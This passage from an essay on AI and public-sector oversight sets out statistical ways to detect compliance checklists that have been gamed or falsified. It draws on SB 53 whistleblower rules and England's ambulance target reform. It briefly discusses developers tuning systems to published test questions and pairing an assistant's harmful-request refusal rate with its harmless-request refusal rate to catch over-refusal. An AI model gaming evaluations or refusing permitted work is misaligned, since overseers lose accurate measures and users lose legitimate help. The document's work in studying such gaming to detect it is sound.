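Employees often know that a control exists only on paper long before a regulator does. Suppose ten people know, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, just enough to make the real control cheaper in the example with $1,000 paperwork. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 10%. These figures are only illustrative, because colleagues influence one another in practice and somebody still has to believe the report and investigate it. But the dismissals at OpenAI that Korbak and colleagues describe could have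 a similar effect, making employees other than the three who lost their jobs less likely to report.

Under SB 53, frontier developers may not stop covered employees from reporting certain concerns, openly or anonymously. The law firm ZwillGen explains that the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities endanger public health or safety, or that the developer has broken the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and, according to Morrison Foerster, give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation.

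The protection has several gaps:

- It covers employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who notices a falsified test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.
- Amendments removed contractors, although outside specialists may be the people who test a model.
- The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk". The text of the Act, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A biased hiring tool would not reach it.
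- Employees can sue, but the legal site Regulatory Oversight says they can obtain only court orders and their lawyers' fees. Someone who lost valuable shares along with a job would need another law to recover the money.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late changes narrowed the law in this way. A narrower law does reduce mistaken reports and the risk that staff leak trade secrets over ordinary disagreements. But a company can limit both by checking reports confidentially, whereas it can't investigate a problem that a frightened contractor never mentions.

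Developers must also give covered employees a notice of their rights every year and have them acknowledge it. The acknowledgments are easy to audit, but a company could collect every signature while its staff remained afraid to speak up. The number of reports is also ambiguous, since zero may mean that nothing is wrong or that people are afraid to report problems. An outside reviewer could instead interview a random sample of staff and contractors in private and ask whether they would report a missing control. The reviewer could also follow several past reports to see what the company changed and whether the people who made them still work there.

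## Detecting a checklist that has stopped working and revising it

A reviewer doesn't have to wait for an employee to report a missing control, because a failing checklist often leaves traces in its own records. It makes sense to begin with the cheapest work:

1. Search the completed forms for statistical warning signs.
2. Repeat a random sample of the checks that the forms report.
3. Take past incidents and find out whether the company had met every item beforehand.
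4. If staff did not do what the forms say, enforce the items. If they did and people still came to harm, change the items.

Each warning sign also has innocent explanations, so none of them proves that anyone cheated.

### Results bunched just inside a limit

If a limit has no influence on what people record, the number of results should change smoothly across it. In Gujarat, auditors' pollution readings bunched just below the legal limit, and at some English ambulance services the number of recorded responses dropped suddenly after eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin explain that inspectors measured that drop by fitting a trend line to the number of calls that crews reached at each time between 7:01 and 8:00, extending the line over the next minute, and comparing the predicted total with the recorded one.

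In an invented example, crews reach 60 patients in the first ten seconds after the seven-minute mark, then 58, 56, 54, 52 and 50 in the next five ten-second intervals. The line predicts 48, 46, 44, 42, 40 and 38 for the six intervals in the following minute, or 258 in all. If the records show only 170, about 88 responses are missing. Falsified times tend to fall in the minute used to fit the line, which makes the prediction less reliable. Fitting the line to earlier minutes reduces this problem.

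A regulator with few results can count how many fall on each side of the pass line. If 16 published impact ratios lie within 0.02 of the 0.8 line that American regulators use for hiring tools, roughly half should fall on each side. Chance alone would put 14 or more above the line only about 0.2% of the time.

Results can cluster just inside a limit for several reasons. At one ambulance service, the records had a spike at every full minute because staff often rounded times to the nearest minute. A company whose ratio was 0.79, just short of the limit, may have improved its tool before publishing, which is what the rule is for, or it may have published nothing. Repeating the measurement for a few results just inside the limit would expose false figures, but only a list of unpublished audits would expose selective publication.

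### Shrinking variation

A measure on which nearly everybody gets the same score no longer helps anyone tell good from bad. CMS, the American agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme, calls such a measure "topped out". CMS's *Topped-out Analysis of Clinical Measures Proposed for the PY 2021 ESRD QIP* (2017) applies two conditions to 14 measures of dialysis clinics:

- The scores at the 75th and 90th percentiles are within two standard errors of each other, so good clinics look the same as very good ones.
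- After CMS removes the top and bottom 5% of scores, the standard deviation is no more than a tenth of the mean.

One measure was the share of patients who received an adequate dose of dialysis. Its trimmed mean was 92.55% and its standard deviation was 3.88. The ratio was 3.88 ÷ 92.55 = 0.04, which met the second condition. But the measure failed the first condition because the two percentiles were 96.0% and 97.7%, about 20 standard errors apart. None of the 14 measures met both conditions.

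Neither condition works well for a small checklist. With 6,000 clinics, the standard error is so small that even a trivial difference counts as real, while with 30 companies a large difference may not. The second condition depends on whether the measure counts the cases with a problem or the cases without it. On average, about 2.2% of dialysis patients had too much calcium in their blood, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Dividing the standard deviation by the 97.8% without the problem gives about 0.02, but dividing it by the 2.2% with the problem gives about 0.7.

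Scores may also converge because everybody has improved, in which case removing the item would save work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *HHVBP Measure removal factors*, which covers home health care, lets CMS drop a measure that has topped out or one whose improvement does not lead to better outcomes for patients. But performance may slip once it is no longer measured. When CMS retired 18 topped-out hospital measures in its rule for 2015, it kept ten as voluntary reports so that it could watch for a decline, according to Morning Consult. Hospitals that volunteer may be the least likely to slip, so occasional checks of a random sample would provide better evidence.

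### Near-identical documents

To compare two risk assessments, a program can list every run of eight consecutive words in each, then divide the number of distinct runs that appear in both by the number that appear in at least one. If each has 1,000 distinct runs and they share 700, the overlap is 700 ÷ 1,300, or about 54%.

Much of that overlap may come from a common template, which is harmless and even helpful. If 600 of the shared runs also appear in the blank form, the reviewer should remove them and repeat the calculation. Each document then has 400 runs, 100 of them shared, and the overlap falls to 100 ÷ 700, or 14%.

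A low figure is weak evidence of real analysis now that a language model can reword the same empty assessment many times. The reviewer should also compare the substance of the documents, including the risks they name, the test results and the changes the company made. A quick way to do this is to swap the product names in two assessments. If a report on a hiring tool still makes sense as a report on a medical chatbot, its author probably didn't analyse either product.

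### Approvals that are almost never refused

An approver who has signed 200 releases without refusing one might be careless or work with excellent teams. To judge which, the reviewer needs an outside estimate of what share of releases deserved refusal. If an independent check of old files suggests 3%, a careful approver would have had only about a 0.2% chance (0.97²⁰⁰) of finding nothing to refuse in 200 releases.

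When an approver refuses few or no releases, the usual innocent explanation is that teams know the approver is strict and fix problems before they apply. A strict approver will still leave evidence, such as returned drafts, postponed launches and approvals with conditions. If the files contain none of these, the reviewer can submit a release with a serious planted flaw and see whether the approver signs it. A quota for refusals would be a mistake, because approvers could meet it by rejecting harmless releases.

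### Scores that rise while harm stays the same

The most informative check is to compare the checklist score with an outcome measure for the same period. Bevan and Hamblin suggest checking ambulance response times against the share of cardiac arrest patients whose hearts start beating again. If crews really arrive sooner, that share should rise. If it doesn't, somebody should ask how the response times improved.

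For a hiring tool, the reviewer might compare the share of versions that pass a bias test with the number of discrimination complaints upheld per 10,000 decisions. A rate is better than a count because complaints rise with use even if the tool stays the same. If the pass rate rises from 70% to 95% over two years while upheld complaints stay at 12 per 10,000, the test may have stopped measuring fairness.

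Other explanations are possible. Complaints may arrive a year after the decisions, an easier complaints form may uncover harm that used to stay hidden, or employers may have started using the tool for harder cases. Chance also matters when incidents are rare. A count that averages ten a year typically varies by about three in either direction, so a real 25% drop would be hard to detect in one year's figures. At 100 incidents a year, the typical variation is about ten, so a 25% drop would be easier to detect.

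### How many attestations to back-check

People can learn to avoid producing warning signs. Ambulance staff who know inspectors look for a jump at eight minutes could spread their false times over the earlier minutes. A back-check is harder to evade because the checker goes back to the thing the form describes.

The rarer the false attestations a reviewer wants to catch, the more attestations the reviewer needs to check. If 5% are false and the reviewer picks at random, each check has a 95% chance of finding a true one. The chance that 59 checks find only true ones is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049, so 59 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false attestation. If only 1% are false, the reviewer needs 299 checks for the same chance.

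These figures assume that a check always recognises a false attestation. If it does so only with probability *s*, and a share *f* of attestations are false, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *f* × *s*)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of checks. The table gives the number needed for a 95% chance.

| Share of attestations that are false | Checks catch every false one | Checks catch 70% | Checks catch half |
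|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 598 |

When there are few attestations, slightly fewer checks are needed, because each check reduces the number left to examine. If there are 100 attestations in total and five are false, 45 accurate checks are enough.

If a reviewer accurately checks 59 attestations and finds none false, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of all attestations are false, but not that every one is true. Finding three false attestations among the 59 would be consistent with an overall rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

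Checks can also wrongly flag true attestations. If they do so 2% of the time, 59 checks of honest forms have about a 70% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so a failed check should lead to a second look before a penalty. The sample also has to be random, because the formula doesn't apply if the company chooses which files to show.

### The incident test

Back-checks show whether staff did what they recorded on the forms, but not whether those steps prevent harm. To find that out, the reviewer can check whether the company had fully met the checklist before each past incident. If it had, either an item did not work or the checklist had no item for that danger. If it hadn't, the problem may be weak enforcement rather than the checklist.

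A list of incidents can mislead unless incident rates are compared between systems that met the checklist and systems that didn't. Suppose 900 of 1,000 systems fully met a checklist, and 18 of 20 serious incidents involved those systems. The incident rate is 2% in both groups, which suggests that the checklist had no effect rather than a harmful one. If each group had ten incidents instead, the rates would be 1.1% for systems that met the checklist and 10% for the rest. Meeting the checklist would then look valuable, even though half the incidents involved systems that met it. The comparison wouldn't prove that the items work, because companies that meet the checklist may be more careful in other ways that make their systems safer.

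The reviewer should use the form as it stood before the incident, because people may fill in gaps afterwards. It also helps to mix in files from systems that had no trouble, without telling the reviewer which are which, because someone who knows that a system failed will easily find a defect in its paperwork.

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) searched 480 incidents from the public AI Incident Database, using keywords and other data, for evidence that organisations had done what the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework ask for after a system is released. They found no evidence of the monitoring described in the AI Act in 77.1% of cases.

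That figure does not mean that 77.1% of organisations broke the law, because the Act's monitoring duties for high-risk systems have not begun to apply, and news reports about accidents seldom mention a company's monitoring plan. Of the 219 incidents to which data protection law applied, 92.2% had too little public evidence to judge. The sample also includes only systems that had incidents, so it cannot show whether monitoring makes an incident less likely.

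Mumtaz and colleagues also found evidence of full or partial compliance with the monitoring duty in 87.5% of the 24 incidents that organisations detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of the rest. They warn that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general. A bigger problem is that they counted how an incident came to light as part of the evidence of monitoring, so the comparison is partly circular. A regulator with access to companies' dated forms could run a much better test.

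### Changing the items

Once the reviewer knows that people follow an item and it still doesn't work, the simplest repair is to replace it. If "Red-team report filed" fails because nobody reads the reports, the new item could require a list of each weakness found, its fix, and the result of repeating the attack.

Some measures need to be paired with an opposing measure. For example, a form that records how many dangerous requests an assistant refuses should also record how many harmless ones it refuses. Refusing more requests of every kind would then improve the first figure but worsen the second, and refusing fewer would do the opposite.

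A regulator can tell how quickly published test questions are becoming less useful by keeping some questions secret. Suppose it holds back a random fifth of its questions and publishes the rest. If a system scores 95% on the published questions and 80% on the secret ones, the 15-point gap is a rough measure of how much its developer has prepared for the published questions. The regulator can track the gap from year to year and replace the published questions when it grows too large.

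An expiry date on a checklist item forces someone to review it even if nobody complains. If the requirement itself expires, anyone who dislikes it only has to delay its replacement. It is safer to keep the requirement in force but stop accepting the old test as evidence, so that a company seeking approval has to find a better one.

None of these repairs questions the reason for the item. The management theorist Chris Argyris distinguished single-loop learning, which corrects an action within existing assumptions, from double-loop learning, which also questions the assumptions. Suppose a company has checked off "Human reviewer assigned", but its hiring tool still rejects too many older applicants. The company could make a single-loop repair by giving the reviewer more time and training. With double-loop learning, it would ask why anyone expected a person who sees one application at a time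 to notice a pattern across thousands. It might then keep the reviewer to catch individual mistakes and assign someone else to compare rejection rates by age.

### Testing the remedies of Gasser and colleagues

In their essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser and colleagues turn Argyris's idea into a programme for AI oversight. They want regulators, auditors and standards bodies to study whether their own measures still work, and they offer three design principles:

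- **Reflexive oversight.** People who run a measure regularly ask whether its categories still make sense. For a platform that maximises user engagement, engineers, independent researchers and affected users would ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure.
- **Metrics pluralism.** Several measures each cover one aspect of a system, and nobody adds them up into a single score. A hiring tool might have separate measures of accuracy, equal selection rates and stability across different sets of applicants.
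- **Learning from metric decay.** When a measure fails, overseers study how it failed before they replace it. Sudden high scores all round, narrowing differences and leaked test questions are among the signals they would watch for.

Manheim's objection that one trick can defeat several measures applies to metrics pluralism. All three measures of the hiring tool could come from the same file of old applications, and a vendor that had tuned its tool to that file would do well on all of them. A second measure adds most when it uses data from a different source and is applied by someone with different interests. Gasser and colleagues ask for evaluators with different incentives, which addresses part of this problem.

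Reflexive oversight replaces some fixed numbers with a procedure, but a company can hold the review meeting, invite the right people and change nothing. In one of the essay's examples, American regulators ask makers of AI medical devices for a plan that says which changes they will make to a device after approval and how they will validate them. This example is weaker than it looks, because the plan covers changes to the product but doesn't require anyone to question the regulator's own measures.

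Rules that keep changing can be unfair. A company should be able to find out what the law expects before it spends money or risks a fine, and an official who can change the test at will can favour a friend. The regulator can avoid much of this unfairness by keeping the rule public and only the questions and dates secret. It can publish the goal, the type of test, the pass mark and the appeals process, and give every company in the same round equally difficult questions.

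Frequent revision can also hide a gradual weakening. Five revisions that each loosen a limit by 10% loosen it by 61% in total, although no single change looks dramatic. Gasser and colleagues write that revising a benchmark "is not a concession to failure". That may encourage honest overseers to admit that a measure has stopped working, but critics of Anthropic's rewritten policy would point out that it is also a convenient thing to say about a rule that has become burdensome.

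The essay ends with the Hubble Space Telescope, which was launched in 1990 with a misshapen mirror. The mirror had passed its tests because the testing instruments were wrong and nobody cross-checked them effectively with an independent test. This is a reason to check the instruments, but it isn't an example of Goodhart's law, because the mirror had not adapted to the tests. An ordinary second measurement would have caught the error, so overseers should probably fund one before they build a new institution to study how their measures become less reliable.

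### How England rewrote its ambulance targets

England's Ambulance Response Programme is an example of questioning an assumption. By 2017, inspectors had known about the gaming of response times for well over a decade, but the programme dealt with a wider problem. The eight-minute target covered about half of all emergency calls, and the rest had no national target.

NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017), a letter from national medical director Bruce Keogh to the Health Secretary, described how ambulance services tried to meet the target. The clock stopped when the first responder arrived, so control rooms sent several vehicles to the same patient and later called some back. One in four vehicles never reached the scene. For a quarter of the patients who needed hospital treatment, the first vehicle to arrive, often a motorbike, could not carry them. In some services, waits for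 calls without a target had doubled in two years.

Better records would not have solved this. The target assumed that patients in half of all calls benefit from an eight-minute response. *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017), the University of Sheffield's independent evaluation, found good evidence of a benefit only for cardiac arrest, which accounts for about 0.6% of calls. A British study of 12,319 patients with apparently life-threatening emergencies had found no difference in death rates when the response took longer than eight minutes.

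NHS England, which runs the health service, tested its changes in two parts. From October 2015, pilot services gave call handlers at least two extra minutes to find out what was wrong before the clock started, unless early questions suggested that the patient might be dying. Four other services kept the old one-minute limit for comparison. Of 30 indicators, 23 improved at the pilot services and two, both for less urgent calls, got worse. Turner and colleagues estimated that the change would free more than 10,000 vehicle responses a week across England.

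The second part replaced the call categories at three services from April 2016, and the first version failed. It put between 73% and 86% of calls in the middle category, "Amber", which left dispatchers with little guidance about whom to help first. The designers tried again that autumn with four categories. If they had launched the first version nationally, every service in England would have had the same problem.

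In July 2017 the government accepted the new standards, which the table compares with the old ones.

| | Old standards | New standards |
|---|---|---|
| Most urgent calls | 3% of calls: 75% within 8 minutes | Category 1, 8% of calls: 7 minutes on average, 90% within 15 |
| Other emergencies | 47% of calls: 75% within 8 minutes | Category 2, 48% of calls: 18 minutes on average, 90% within 40 |
| Less urgent calls | 50% of calls: no national standard | Category 3, 34% of calls: 90% within 2 hours. Category 4, 10% of calls: 90% within 3 hours |
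| Time to assess a call that is not in the top category | Up to 1 minute | Up to 4 minutes |
| What stops the clock | The first responder | Outside Category 1, the vehicle that takes the patient to hospital, if the patient needs one |

When the measure is an average, a response after eight minutes and one second is only a second worse than one after eight minutes, so services gain almost nothing by "correcting" it. The 90% limits discourage services from improving the average by abandoning the patients who are hardest to reach. NHS England also added measures that span more than one organisation, such as the time from a stroke patient's emergency call to a brain scan or clot-dissolving treatment.

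In his letter, Keogh called the evidence "comprehensive and compelling" and estimated that the changes could save up to 250 lives a year. The evaluation did find strong evidence for the extra assessment time. But it had no comparison group for the new categories, so it concluded that they could not be judged better or worse than the old ones. It also could not assess patients' health outcomes in any detail.

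### What followed the ambulance reform

Response times improved briefly and then got much worse. Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* (2025) reports an average Category 1 response time of 6 minutes 54 seconds in May 2019, within the new standard, which services last met in April 2021. The Category 2 average reached 1 hour 33 minutes in December 2022, five times the limit. By July 2026 it had fallen to 29 minutes 49 seconds, and the Category 1 average was exactly eight minutes, according to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026).

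These figures can't show whether the reform worked. The pandemic, rising demand and long queues outside hospitals all affected response times, and nobody knows how the old system would have performed under the same conditions. *Call to hospital times for suspected stroke patients in the North East of England* reports, for example, that the typical time from call to hospital rose from 41 minutes in 2011 to 68 in 2017. The region adopted the reform only in 2017, so the reform can explain at most a small part of the rise.

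The new measures at least made the deterioration visible, including for patients whom the old targets had ignored. But as Moullin (2018) pointed out in *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, a crew could arrive on time, do little and still meet the target. NHS England now measures some of the care itself. In March 2026, for example, 57.9% of a sample of older people whom crews treated after a fall and left at home had received the full set of recommended checks. Services with more than 300 such patients a month report on a random sample of 300. But Wankhade, Murphy and Heath told a House of Lords committee in *Written evidence (AES0028)* that response times still dominate how people judge ambulance services.

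Classification also needs watching. In May 2025 about 13% of incidents were in Category 1, compared with the 8% of calls that NHS England had expected. The difference may be because patients are sicker or because incidents are not quite the same as calls, but it could also be because control rooms have started to put easier cases in the top category. Somebody should check a random sample of the call recordings to find out.

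### Keeping revision honest

The ambulance reform, which loosened the time limit for nearly half of all calls, was made more openly than most revisions. The Health Secretary, Hunt (2017), published the evaluation and the recommendations of Keogh, the medical director, on the same day as the decision. Anyone could therefore see that the evaluators were less confident than Keogh.

In March 2017, an internal board paper, NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017), proposed that services reach 90% of Category 2 patients within 36 minutes and 90% of Category 3 patients within 90 minutes. By July, those limits had risen to 40 and 120 minutes, and the target for the average Category 1 response had dropped from seven and a half minutes to seven. The July letter does not explain these three changes, though there may have been good reasons for them. A published revision should list each change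 from the previous draft as well as from the old rule.

NHS England also lost the chance to compare the old and new measures directly, because figures for the old categories stopped when the three trial services switched to the new ones (NHS England, 2017). The services could have kept labelling each call under both systems while using only the new one to send ambulances. The old figures might have worsened for good reasons, since the reform deliberately let some patients wait longer, but readers could have seen which patients those were.

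An AI company or regulator can make much the same comparison with old files. Suppose it applies a new release checklist to the last 200 releases. Twelve that failed the old checklist now pass, and three that passed now fail. The new version is looser overall, even if no one meant it to be. If those 12 releases proved harmless, that supports the revision. The company or regulator should also compare each new version with the original, or small changes will add up unnoticed.

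A company should be free to tighten its rules at once, but any loosening should need approval from someone who gains nothing from it. The Code of Federal Regulations gives some protection of this kind to the measures in one American hospital payment programme. They stay in force unless CMS removes or replaces them through rulemaking, which normally means publishing a proposal and inviting comments. In England, new ambulance standards needed a change to regulations, so NHS England could not relax them alone. The government that approved them also benefits when services meet their targets, so it was not entirely disinterested.

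Outside approval takes time, and a checklist may need an urgent change when an item turns out to be impossible or harmful. A temporary exception with an end date can cover this if people can see the original standard and how long the exception has lasted. In January 2023, officials in England raised the target for the average Category 2 ambulance response from 18 minutes to 30 for the coming financial year, then kept it at 30 for two more years. The target for 2026–27 is 25 minutes, and NHS Providers gives 2028–29 as the date for returning to 18. Four of England's ten ambulance trusts already expect to miss this year's target, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Trusts expect to miss emergency care target*. Each extension of an exception should require a new approval and explanation, and the original standard should return automatically if nobody provides them.
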